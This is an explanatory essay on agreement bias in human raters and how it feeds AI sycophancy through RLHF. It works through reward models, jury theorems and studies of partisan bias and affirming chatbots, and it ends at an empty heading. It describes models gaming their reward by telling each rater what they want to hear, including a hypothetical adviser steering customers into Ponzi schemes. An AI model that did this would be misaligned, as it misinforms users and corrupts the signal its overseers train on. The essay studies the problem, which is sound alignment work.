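# Agreement bias in human raters, and how tailored answers get past a diverse rating pool

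## How human ratings train a model, and what a diverse pool is meant to catch

Agreement bias is the tendency to rate an answer higher than its quality justifies because it matches one's own view. Companies train AI language models partly on people's ratings, which makes the models produce more of whatever those people rated highly. If raters reward agreement, a model is likely to become sycophantic, endorsing a user's view, or a user's opinion of their own work, when an accurate or well-judged answer would differ.

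Developers combine ratings from a diverse pool of people, hoping that one person's biases will offset another's. Whether this works against agreement bias depends on how they use the ratings to train the model.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The standard way to train a model on human ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. OpenAI's InstructGPT project established this procedure, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes each step.

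OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned only to continue a text, and hired about 40 contractors to write good answers for it to imitate. The contractors also ranked the model's answers to a given prompt. In the simplest case, a rater picks the better of two answers, which makes a pairwise comparison. OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers at once to save time, since a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model's training uses only which answer won each comparison, not the rater's reason for choosing it. Contractors who choose an answer because it is accurate therefore produce the same data as contractors who choose it because it is pleasant to hear.

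The reward model takes a prompt and an answer together and returns one number, the reward. To connect that number with people's choices, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, state it, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in reward. Write d for the reward of A minus the reward of B. Then

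P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose A has a reward of 1.5 and B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that raters will choose A about 73% of the time. A difference of zero gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every reward would change none of these predictions, so the zero point can be set anywhere. Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of the answers their contractors had written.

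Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each choice is −ln P, where P is the probability the model had assigned to the answer the rater picked. This penalty is 0.31 if the model scored the picked answer one point above the other, and 1.31 if it scored it one point below. When 73% of raters pick A over B, the best fit scores A about one point above B, because that gap gives A a 73% probability of being picked.

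So a reward is roughly a record of how often people chose something, put on a convenient scale. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using data from the AI company Anthropic. The reward models they trained only on judgments of helpfulness predicted very accurately how often people would prefer one answer to another. But a reward model that predicts preferences well will also predict any preference for being agreed with.

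In the last step the language model plays the part of what reinforcement learning calls a policy, a rule that turns prompts into answers. It receives a prompt and writes an answer, the reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. For InstructGPT this stage used about 31,000 prompts, with no human labels at all. Shapira and colleagues write the goal as maximizing

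average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy, starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence term measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting model's. It limits that movement, and a larger β loosens the limit. Developers want this limit because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy optimized hard enough against it will find answers that score well without being good.

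Human preferences no longer dominate this part of training as they did when ChatGPT appeared. According to Lambert, RLHF is now one component among several, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct. Language models also make many of the judgments that people once made. A model can't get a higher score by flattering a program that checks a calculation. But no such program exists for a question about immigration policy or a request for comments on a first novel, so developers still depend on someone's judgment of which answer is better.

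### Who writes the prompt and who rates the answer

Agreement bias depends a good deal on whether the rater is the person whose views appear in the prompt. Developers have arranged this in at least three ways.

InstructGPT's contractors mostly judged answers to prompts that customers had submitted to OpenAI, and their instructions asked them to infer what the customer wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor who has only the prompt to go on may misread the customer's intention. The advantage is that the contractor doesn't necessarily share the customer's opinion. If a customer writes that rent control obviously works and asks for comment, the contractor who compares the answers may agree, disagree or not care.

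Anthropic's annotators wrote their own prompts. In the set-up Bai and colleagues describe, a crowdworker chatted with the model about any topic or task, saw two answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer. The helpfulness data contained roughly 118,000 comparisons. In this arrangement, called author-coupled labelling, the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, so any opinion the prompt reveals is the rater's own.

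The third group is ordinary users, who write a prompt because they want something, read the answer, and sometimes press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Their ratings are also author-coupled, and usually concern a single answer rather than a comparison. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that added these ratings as a further reward signal, to be weighed with others such as correctness and safety. OpenAI reasoned, sensibly enough, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it also conceded that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

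Lambert lists as an open question whether it would be better to separate the two roles everywhere, credits the researcher John Schulman with inspiring the question, and gives avoiding sycophancy as the reason for asking it. A conversation of several turns has to happen in real time, which is hard to do if a second person must first choose which answer the first person will see.

### Why many raters should be harder to fool

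Raters disagree often. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers on only about 63%. Bai and colleagues nevertheless chose not to filter workers by the quality of their labels. Their stated hope was that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would serve about as well as a smaller set of carefully checked judgments. (The crowd was smaller than the phrase suggests. At one stage about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.)

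Several raters can catch errors that one would miss. A plausible falsehood can get past a single rater because of one blind spot. But if five raters each miss a certain kind of error 40% of the time, and their lapses are independent, all five will miss it only about 1% of the time. A varied pool looks attractive because people with different backgrounds, such as a nurse, an accountant and a retired soldier, are unlikely to have the same blind spots.

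The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic mathematical version of this idea in 1785. In his jury theorem, a group chooses by majority vote between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Each member has the same probability of voting correctly, which is greater than one half, and members are right or wrong independently of one another. As the group grows (through odd sizes, to avoid ties), the probability that the majority is correct rises toward 1. If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority is correct about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

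If p, each voter's chance of being right, falls to 40%, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. There must also be a correct alternative that doesn't depend on how the group votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that critics doubt this holds for many political and moral decisions. The same doubt applies to a comparison between two pieces of career advice.

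The independence premise is the most problematic. Jurors who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they heard the same misleading witness, or because they share a language or method. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the premise "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still do better than small groups. In this kind of model, if the shared evidence misleads people on one question in five and points the right way on the rest, even an enormous jury will be wrong on one question in five.

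Raters with different backgrounds can still make the same error. Bai and colleagues told their workers that lying is not helpful, yet the workers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. Such an answer looks well sourced to anyone who doesn't click the links, whatever their politics or profession. A diverse pool helps to the extent that its raters' errors are less correlated, so variety of opinion does little to catch a fault that nobody checks for.

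The jurors must also all judge the same case. If each juror sat through a different trial, argued by a lawyer who had studied that juror in advance, a count of their votes would be meaningless. RLHF is closer to this than talk of crowds implies. To limit cost, most of the comparisons for InstructGPT were each labelled by only one contractor. The judgments were pooled afterwards, when a single reward model had to fit thousands of them, made by different people about different prompts.

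Ouyang and colleagues divided their contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested the models on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This is good evidence that pooling ratings in a reward model captures something raters have in common, beyond the quirks of particular contractors. But it doesn't show how much of that is shared good judgment and how much is shared weakness, because both would carry over to a new group.

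### The argument about agreement

The suspicion that training would exploit such weaknesses predates most of the evidence for it. Cotra (2021), in *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, compared the developer to an eight-year-old heir who must hire an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. Some applicants are honest, while others, whom Cotra calls Sycophants, will do whatever pleases the child in the short term, and the child cannot tell them apart by interviewing them. A model trained on human evaluations might similarly come to pursue approval, because fallible evaluators sometimes approve of things that only look good. Cotra's example is a model acting as a financial adviser that puts its customers into Ponzi schemes because the apparent returns earn high approval. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked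 for evidence of this hypothesis in real preference data. One possible remedy they list is aggregating the preferences of more people.

Adding more people would not help much against the Ponzi scheme, which looks good to customers whatever their opinions, but it seems more likely to help against agreement bias. Raters tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with, and because their opinions differ, the bias pulls their ratings in different directions. If a mixed pool rates an answer in favour of rent control, supporters will mark it up and opponents will mark it down. The two errors roughly cancel if the pool is balanced and the biases are similar in strength.

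The two camps' biases cancel because both judged the same answer. A model could instead tell the supporter that rent control works and the opponent that it fails. This is tailoring, or changing the substance of an answer according to the view of the person who will read or rate it. Every rater then adds the agreement bonus and none subtracts it, so a more diverse pool doesn't remove the bias. The reward model scores each answer together with its prompt, so where the prompt reveals the rater's view, it can learn to reward agreement with whoever is asking, without favouring either opinion.

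This argument could fail in several ways. Raters might care less about agreement than it requires, or care about it only on a few subjects. The model might be unable to infer a rater's views reliably. And because raters also value accuracy, the reward model fitted to their choices might learn a rule under which tailoring an answer doesn't raise its score.

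## Why people rate agreement highly whatever their opinion

A model benefits from tailoring its answers to raters only if many of them give higher ratings to answers they agree with and their opinions differ. If only a few raters favored agreement, tailoring would gain the model little, and if everyone wanted to hear the same opinion, the model could give that opinion to everybody.

Psychologists were studying this habit long before chatbots existed, often with politics as the subject. They usually write two versions of a piece of information that are as alike as possible, except that one supports the reader's side and the other the opposing side. Both versions are equally good, so any difference in how people rate them must come from something other than quality.

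### Two camps judge the same evidence

*At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) describes a typical experiment of this kind, which Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published in 1979. Lord's team recruited 48 students with strong views for or against the death penalty and asked them to judge the methods of fictitious research on whether it deters murder. Two versions of the research used the same method, but one found that the death penalty lowered the homicide rate and the other found that it raised the rate. Supporters and opponents both rated the research as better conducted when the results supported their side.

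Other experiments keep an idea the same and change who backs it. In a 2003 study, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed Democrats and Republicans identical welfare policies and varied only which party in Congress supposedly supported them. Members of both parties liked a policy more when they were told their own party supported it.

Ditto and colleagues combined 51 such experiments, with 18,815 participants in all. They included only experiments in which liberals and conservatives judged nearly identical material, for example by rating how sound a study's methods were or whether a politician had behaved acceptably. They left out experiments that measured only people's general attitude to a subject after reading, because someone can judge a contrary study fairly and still keep most of their original opinion. For each experiment they calculated a correlation, r, which is zero if people rate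 both versions alike and positive if they favour the version that suits their politics.

| | Mean r | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | .245 | .208 to .280 |
| Liberals | .235 | .192 to .276 |
| Conservatives | .255 | .205 to .304 |
| Conservatives compared with liberals, within each experiment | .009 | −.020 to .038 |

A correlation of .245 corresponds to a gap of about half a standard deviation between the average ratings of the two versions. If one person reads the congenial version and another reads the uncongenial one, the first will give the higher rating roughly 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. So the effect is moderate, and people clearly respond to other things as well.

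The two camps' near-equal scores are what a shared structure with varying content would produce. A simple way to write the idea down is

rating = quality + b × m

Here m is +1 when the information supports the reader's view and −1 when it opposes that view, and b is the strength of the bias. If people share this bias structure, b should be positive and similar in size even in groups with opposing opinions.

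The results could have come out differently. Some psychologists expected conservatives to be more biased, because other research links conservatism to discomfort with uncertainty and threat. The conservatives' correlation would then have been well above the liberals'. Or, if people had found the same conclusion more believable whatever their politics, one camp's correlation would have been positive and the other's negative, because Ditto and colleagues counted conservatives as biased only if they favoured conservative-friendly material. This happened in a few experiments, but not on average. In one sample that judged evidence on gun control, the liberals' correlation was .270 and the conservatives' was −.248, so both camps gave higher marks to the findings liberals would welcome.

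The strength of the bias varied between experiments, from .001 to .696. Ditto and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new experiment would usually lie between almost nothing and .486. They couldn't explain this variation. The type of sample, the political topic and whether the material was scientific made no significant difference. The death-penalty experiment had one of the largest effects (.643), so it is a poor guide to the usual size. Unpublished experiments showed a weaker bias (.139) than published ones (.266), which suggests that the overall average may be somewhat too high. All the participants were American, and comparing two blocs reveals little about people with moderate views.

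### Whether the preference is a mistake

Baron and Jost (2019), in *False Equivalence*, object that Ditto and colleagues did not measure an irrational bias, because people ought to use what they already know when they judge something new. Someone who hears that it snowed in Cairo last July will sensibly doubt the report. *The Bias That Divides Us*, an essay in Quillette, points out that scientists treat surprising data the same way, because the sources of data aren't perfectly reliable.

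A small calculation shows how far this objection can go. Suppose that a sound study always finds the truth, that a flawed one is equally likely to find either result, and that half of all studies are flawed. A reader who is 90% sure that the death penalty doesn't deter murder picks up a study that found no deterrence. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, the chance that this study is sound is

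(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 64%

If the study did find deterrence, 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the chance falls to 17%. A reader with the opposite belief would get the same two figures, reversed. Two perfectly rational camps would therefore each rate research that supports their own view higher, by the same amount. Equal scores on both sides don't show by themselves that anyone is being unreasonable.

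Replying for the team in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto (2019) argued that Bayes' theorem gives a rule for combining a prior belief with new evidence, but not for judging how strong the evidence is. People need independent grounds for that, such as the quality of a study's design. A reader who judged evidence only by its fit with existing beliefs would dismiss everything that contradicted them and could never discover a mistake. Participants in the death-penalty experiment had independent grounds because they could read about the method. If the reader in the earlier calculation had read the method carefully and been 95% confident that the study was sound before seeing the result, the two figures would have been 97% and 79%. Knowing more about a study's quality therefore reduces the rational gap but doesn't eliminate it.

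Ditto also gives examples that are hard to explain as rational caution. Viewers of a protest video were more likely to think the protesters' behaviour met the legal definition of intimidation if they opposed the cause. People judged the same dirty campaign trick more harshly when the other party used it. They also accepted an ambiguous mark on a ballot as a valid vote if it favoured their own candidate, but not if it favoured the opponent. The ballot example is the most striking but the weakest, since its effect in the meta-analysis was only .041 among 100 people, too small to distinguish from zero. The protest video (.366) and the campaign trick (.194) are better evidence.

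Ditto's team also described results of this kind to 401 online workers and asked whether the results showed bias. More than 90% said yes in every case, including 98% for rating a study's methods by its conclusion. This suggests that raters wouldn't defend the habit if someone pointed it out, though majority opinion doesn't settle whether it is rational.

The team concedes that it can be sensible to prefer an unfamiliar policy because a trusted party supports it, much as people follow a knowledgeable friend's advice. But party labels can't account for the whole effect, because the bias was about as strong in experiments that changed the content of the information (.236) as in those that changed its source (.251). A more basic problem is that experimenters can only make people want to accept or reject something by giving them different information, and that information might itself justify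 a different judgment.

This dispute matters less for training a language model than for judging the people involved. A rater who marks down an unwelcome answer because it is improbable given what they already believe produces the same data as one who does it out of loyalty. If two raters hold contradictory beliefs about a matter of fact, one of them is wrong, even if their reasoning was sound, so a model that tells each of them what they find credible misinforms one of them.

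### Expert reviewers

Companies sometimes hire specialists to rate answers. A classic experiment on scientific reviewers gives some reason to doubt that training in how to assess evidence weakens the habit of rating agreement highly. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short manuscript to 75 reviewers for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which championed behaviourist psychology, and received 67 reviews. The manuscript described an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity makes them less interested in it once the rewards stop. Behaviourists of the time almost uniformly denied that rewards have this effect.

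Some reviewers read results that supported the behaviourist position, and others read results that contradicted it. Mahoney created the contrary version by swapping the labels and data of two curves, leaving the introduction and method unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers rated the method 4.2 on average when the results suited their views and 2.4 when they did not. They typically recommended accepting the first version with moderate revisions, and either rejecting the second or requiring major changes.

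The manuscript also contained an error that Mahoney had overlooked. It reported dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible, and the table of results then gave data for twelve. Only 3 of the 12 reviewers who read results that supported their views pointed this out, compared with 10 of the 14 who read results that contradicted them. The bias may therefore work partly by making reviewers look harder for faults when they dislike a conclusion. If raters of AI answers do the same, they may sincerely believe that an answer they agree with contains fewer mistakes, because they didn't look as hard for them.

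Mahoney's groups were small, and he inferred the reviewers' opinions from their association with the journal. He also tested only one side of the debate. To show that experts favor results that match their own opinion, whatever it is, he would have needed a second group of reviewers who believed that rewards undermine interest. They would presumably have preferred the other version.

Experts can also all be biased in the same direction. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarizes a trial by Emerson and colleagues in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each read one of two versions of a clinical trial report. The versions were identical except for whether the treatment made a difference. Reviewers scored the method higher when the finding was positive, and detected more errors when the trial found no difference.

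### When the agreement comes from an AI

In political experiments, people judge studies and policies, whereas an AI system's answer often concerns the rater personally and replies to something the rater has just said. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how people rate such answers in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

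The first two experiments used four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. In all four cases, the voters had sided against the poster. Participants imagined being the poster, without learning the verdict, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the voters. In the third experiment, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, one version of the chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, and the other was instructed to treat them as the opposite.

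In every experiment, people rated the affirming answers higher for quality. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.64 and 0.90 points for the imagined disputes and 0.46 points for the live conversations, or 9% to 15%. People also trusted the affirming chatbot more to be competent and moral. In the live conversations, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether people were simply responding to friendliness. In one experiment they gave half the replies a warm, informal tone and the other half a neutral, machine-like one. Tone had no significant effect on the quality ratings, but taking the person's side raised them. In another experiment they told some participants that a human had written the reply. This raised the ratings too, but people still preferred to hear that they were in the right.

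The imagined disputes test agreement bias more cleanly than the live conversations do, because the affirming reply scored higher even though it contradicted the verdict of many outside readers. In the live conversations, nobody had established who was in the right. A chatbot instructed to condemn the user's behaviour would sometimes have condemned someone blameless, and a low rating would have been fair. None of the three experiments included a neutral reply, so they can't show how much people were rewarding agreement and how much they were punishing disapproval. The researchers considered a neutral version but found that people often took it as implicit approval.

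In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation with a chatbot that either supported their views or stayed impartial and offered several perspectives. Both chatbots had the same instructions on tone. The supportive chatbot got higher ratings than the impartial one for validation (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for understanding and care (by 0.54). Its ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were not significantly higher.

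Participants could evidently tell these qualities apart when asked about each one separately. But in a pairwise comparison, raters have to express everything they liked about an answer in one choice.

The appeal of agreement doesn't seem to wear off quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Participants who had a chatbot talked to it every other day. Users of the agreeing chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful than users of the neutral one did. They also felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed, although the chatbot retained nothing from earlier conversations.

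Agreement may be pleasant partly because it flatters. Steve Rathje and colleagues had 1,083 Americans discuss gun control with GPT-4o, which was instructed to validate and affirm the people in one group. They later extended the research to abortion, immigration and healthcare. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, agreement made people think better of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind after three weeks of conversations about personal matters, so flattery is at most part of why people like agreement.

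Agreement seems to matter less in some settings, such as fact-checking. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot that searched different news outlets, and had 705 Americans use them to check political headlines. People came to trust false headlines less and true ones more, even when the chatbot's politics opposed their own. The mismatch made a difference only when a true headline was also politically distant from the participant, in which case the chatbot raised trust by less.

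He and colleagues measured whether people believed the headline, not how highly they would have rated the chatbot's answer. Someone can accept a correction and still resent it. But these corrections would have failed if people dismissed everything that came from the other side. Perhaps agreement matters less when a question has a definite answer and the reader can see the sources than when someone asks whether they treated their sister fairly.

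### Holding the view and siding with the asker

A rater may prefer an answer that agrees with the user because they share the user's opinion and the answer looks correct to them. They may also side with the user and think that a good answer is one the user would be glad to receive.

In the political experiments, nobody had asked a question, so only the rater's own opinion was involved. When people rate answers to their own prompts, as in Cheng's live conversations, both motives lead them to favour the same answer, so the motives' effects can't be separated.

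The imagined disputes come closer to showing the effect of siding with the asker. Participants had no quarrel of their own to defend and took a stranger's side only because they were told to, yet they still preferred the reply that supported the stranger. The effect was at least as large as among people discussing their own conflicts, but the comparison is rough because one group read a single reply and the other had a long conversation. Some participants may also have privately agreed with the stranger. Their answers don't show this because they judged the behaviour from the stranger's perspective.

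A better test would use cases where the two motives lead to different preferences. Suppose a rater who supports rent control compares two answers to a prompt whose author opposes it. The rater will prefer the answer in favour of rent control if they follow their own opinion, and the answer against it if they side with the author.

The difference matters when companies ask contractors to judge what a customer wanted, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Contractors who go by their own opinions will reward agreement with the customer only when they share the customer's view, so a group with mixed views will be divided. But if contractors conclude that customers want agreement, they will all reward it, whatever they think about rent control. Having contractors with different opinions then doesn't stop the group from rewarding agreement, even when all of them judge the same answer.

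### People who prefer a challenge

The results so far are averages, so a gap of half a standard deviation could come from a moderate bias in nearly everyone or a strong bias in a minority. An experiment that shows each person only one version can't distinguish between the two.

Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect on ratings depended on people's demographics, personality, attitudes to AI, or experience of using it, and found no significant differences. So the habit of rating agreement highly doesn't seem to be limited to one group, such as young people or people who know little about technology. People may still differ in ways that these traits don't predict.

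A direct choice between chatbots suggests that people prefer agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people hold short conversations with three unlabelled chatbots, one that agreed, one that was neutral and one that questioned the user's views and offered counterarguments. When asked which they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the third expected from an even split. The paper's test statistic implies that the other 227 people split about 125 to 102 between the remaining two, so at least a fifth of all participants chose the chatbot that challenged them.

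In the formula above, b must be close to zero or even negative for some people, at least when they want personal advice. Choosing a conversation partner differs from rating an answer, and someone who enjoys being challenged about a career move may tolerate it less on abortion. But the result makes it unlikely that every rater in a large pool rewards agreement. A model that agreed with everyone would please most raters and annoy a sizeable minority, unless it could recognize that minority and argue with them instead.

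People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice, while those who chose the agreeing one more often said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. But wanting objective advice only partly protects people against favoring agreement, because they don't always recognize it. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the affirming chatbot as objective, fair or honest, and they used such words about as often as participants whose chatbot had told them they were wrong.

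## What averaging removes when everyone sees one answer, and when each rater sees their own

The formula above for bias in people, rating = quality + b × m, also shows when a diverse pool of raters cancels that bias and when it doesn't. Suppose someone asks a model whether rent control works. The model can give a balanced, honest answer or one that takes a side.

In an example with made-up numbers, the balanced answer has a quality of 7. It neither confirms nor contradicts anyone's opinion, so m is 0 and every rater gives it a 7. A one-sided answer loses 1 point of quality because it leaves out good counterarguments. The bias b is 1.5 points.

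Suppose first that every rater reads the same answer in favour of rent control. Supporters give it 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 and opponents give it 6 − 1.5 = 4.5. Each rater is wrong by 1.5 points, but in an evenly split pool the errors cancel. The average is 6, the score the answer deserves, and the balanced answer wins by one point. If 90% of the pool supports rent control, the average rises to 0.9 × 7.5 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 7.2, and the one-sided answer wins. Developers recruit diverse raters to prevent this, and it works when every rater sees the same answer.

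If the model instead writes a separate answer for each rater, telling supporters that rent control works and opponents that it fails, every rater gives the answer they see a 7.5.

| Average rating | Pool split 50 to 50 | Pool split 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced answer | 7 | 7 |
| Same one-sided answer for everyone | 6 | 7.2 |
| Answer fitted to each rater | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Replacing the lopsided pool with the even one would lower the one-sided answer's score by 1.2 points but leave the tailored answers' scores unchanged, even though each tailored answer is still worth only 6.

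### How accurate the guess has to be

So far the model has always known what the rater thinks. Let a be the probability that it guesses correctly. A correct guess adds b to the rating and a wrong one subtracts it, so the expected bonus is ab − (1 − a)b, or b(2a − 1). When everyone sees the same one-sided answer, the share of the pool that holds the favoured view, p, takes the place of a. With q for the quality of the balanced answer and c for the cost of taking a side, the average ratings are

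same one-sided answer for everyone: q − c + b(2p − 1)

answer fitted to each rater: q − c + b(2a − 1)

The balanced answer gets q. Tailoring beats it when b(2a − 1) is greater than c, which means

a > 1/2 + c/(2b)

With c = 1 and b = 1.5, the break-even accuracy is 1/2 + 1/3, or about 83%. The same break-even point applies to one-sided flattery if we replace the accuracy, a, with p, the share of the pool that holds the favoured view. One-sided flattery therefore yields a net gain only if p is above 83%.

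If the model loses half a point for taking a side instead of a whole one, it needs to guess right only 67% of the time. If it loses nothing, as might happen on a question of taste, any guess better than a coin toss is enough. But once c is as large as b, tailoring can't win even if the model knows every rater's opinion for certain.

Making the pool more diverse lowers p but barely changes a if the guess comes from the prompt. A landlord who complains about rent control while asking about it reveals the same information whether the other raters are landlords or tenants. Diversity does hinder a model that has no information about individual raters and always guesses the majority opinion. That guess is right 90% of the time in the lopsided pool and 50% of the time in the even pool.

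The model doesn't need 83% accuracy across all prompts either, because it can choose to tailor its answers only when it is confident of the rater's view. Suppose it can guess that view with 95% accuracy on one prompt in five and has no clue on the rest. If it guessed on every prompt, it would be right 59% of the time. But if it tailored its answers on the revealing prompts and gave balanced answers on the rest, it would average 7.07, slightly more than an honest model. How often real prompts are that revealing would have to be measured.

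### Why more raters or a majority vote don't help

Ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to opinion, such as tiredness or taste in prose. Suppose this noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, and one group of raters reads perfectly tailored answers while another group of the same size reads balanced ones. The tailored answers get the higher average about 71% of the time with 10 people in each group, and about 96% of the time with 100. Hiring more raters makes this wrong result more likely because averaging removes the noise, which is as often positive as negative, but leaves the agreement bonus, which is positive for everybody.

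A majority vote is worse than an average at penalizing tailored answers. Suppose each rater chooses between the balanced answer and one tailored to them. Raters whose opinion the model guessed correctly score the tailored answer 7.5 and the balanced one 7, while those it misjudged score them 4.5 and 7. Tailoring wins the vote whenever the model guesses right more than half the time, because a vote doesn't count how strongly the misjudged raters preferred the balanced answer.

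Pairwise comparisons are votes of this kind, though real choices are less predictable. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, with one rating point equal to one unit of reward, the break-even accuracy for winning most of the votes is about 78%. It is 50% when voters are perfectly consistent and 83% when ratings are averaged.

Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to be independent and competent, where competent means more likely to choose correctly than wrongly. Raters who read separate, tailored answers can still be independent, but they are no longer competent, because each is now more likely to choose wrongly.

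In this example, 101 raters are drawn from an evenly divided population, and a vote for the balanced answer counts as correct. If they all compare it with the same one-sided answer, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that they vote correctly about 65% of the time on average, and the majority is right in more than 99% of cases. If each rater compares it with an answer slanted their own way, they vote correctly only 38% of the time, and the majority is right in fewer than 1% of cases, even though the raters and their biases are the same.

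Jury theorists have tended to worry about jurors sharing the same evidence, which Dietrich and List analyse in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*. Tailoring gives each rater different evidence, which would seem to solve that problem, except that the evidence comes from a model that is rewarded for pleasing them.

### How many people judge each answer

Opposite biases can cancel on a particular answer only if people with opposite opinions rate it. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) points out that a dataset can have diverse annotators who each rate a different set of answers. Each answer may then have had only one rater.

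Cost is the main reason for collecting only one label per comparison, as it was for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that repeated labelling could reveal where contractors disagree, and so where one model is unlikely to suit them all. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the most common choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), OpenAI generally gave 5% of its ranking tasks to ten labellers each to check the quality of their work.

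Collecting one judgment per comparison is sensible if the only problem is random error. A developer with 10,000 judgments can cover 10,000 comparisons once or 2,000 comparisons five times, and a reward model fitted to all the data will smooth out individual mistakes either way. Using one judgment is riskier when a model tailors its answers to each rater, because the only person who judges an answer may be the person it flatters.

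| Data | Who wrote the prompt | Raters per comparison |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Mostly customers | Usually 1 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | The rater | 1 |
| Chatbot Arena | The rater | 1 |
| MultiPref | Mostly other users | 4 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Other users | 3 to 5 |
| Community Alignment | Researchers or the rater | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Chatbot Arena is the clearest case of a huge pool of raters in which only one rater sees each answer. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public website where visitors type whatever they like, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The votes feed a widely cited leaderboard. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) observes that hiding the models' names stops visitors from voting on reputation. Visitors can still vote for the answer that agrees with them, and no visitor with a different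 opinion votes on the same pair of answers.

Some newer datasets have several people judge each comparison. MultiPref uses two crowdworkers and two people with graduate degrees in a relevant subject. According to *Diverging Preferences* (2024), their preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs. Researchers don't always use all four judgments. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), for example, trained on one of them, picked at random, to imitate typical RLHF data.

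For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five judgments per comparison from a pool of more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. They kept the three that agreed most and discarded the comparison if even those were far apart. This is a reasonable way to remove careless work, and much of the data concerns code or science, where outliers are often mistakes. On a political question, though, it could remove the minority's judgments. If three supporters and two opponents of rent control rated the one-sided answer from the example, the filter would raise its average from 6.3 across all five to 7.5 across the three who agree, enough to turn it from the losing answer into the winning one.

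Community Alignment, a Meta dataset of more than 233,000 comparisons, has the largest overlap between raters. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had at least ten people judge the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts. They contrast this with PRISM, which has 1,500 annotators but only one per prompt. Even in Community Alignment, the annotators wrote every prompt after the first turn of a conversation, so from then on they judged answers to their own prompts.

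Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves matters as much as how many raters there are. If contractors judge answers to a stranger's prompt by their own opinions, the result again depends on p. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that author-coupled labelling produces more sycophantic models than independent labelling, to the extent that raters favour their own beliefs.

### Public and private messages in economics

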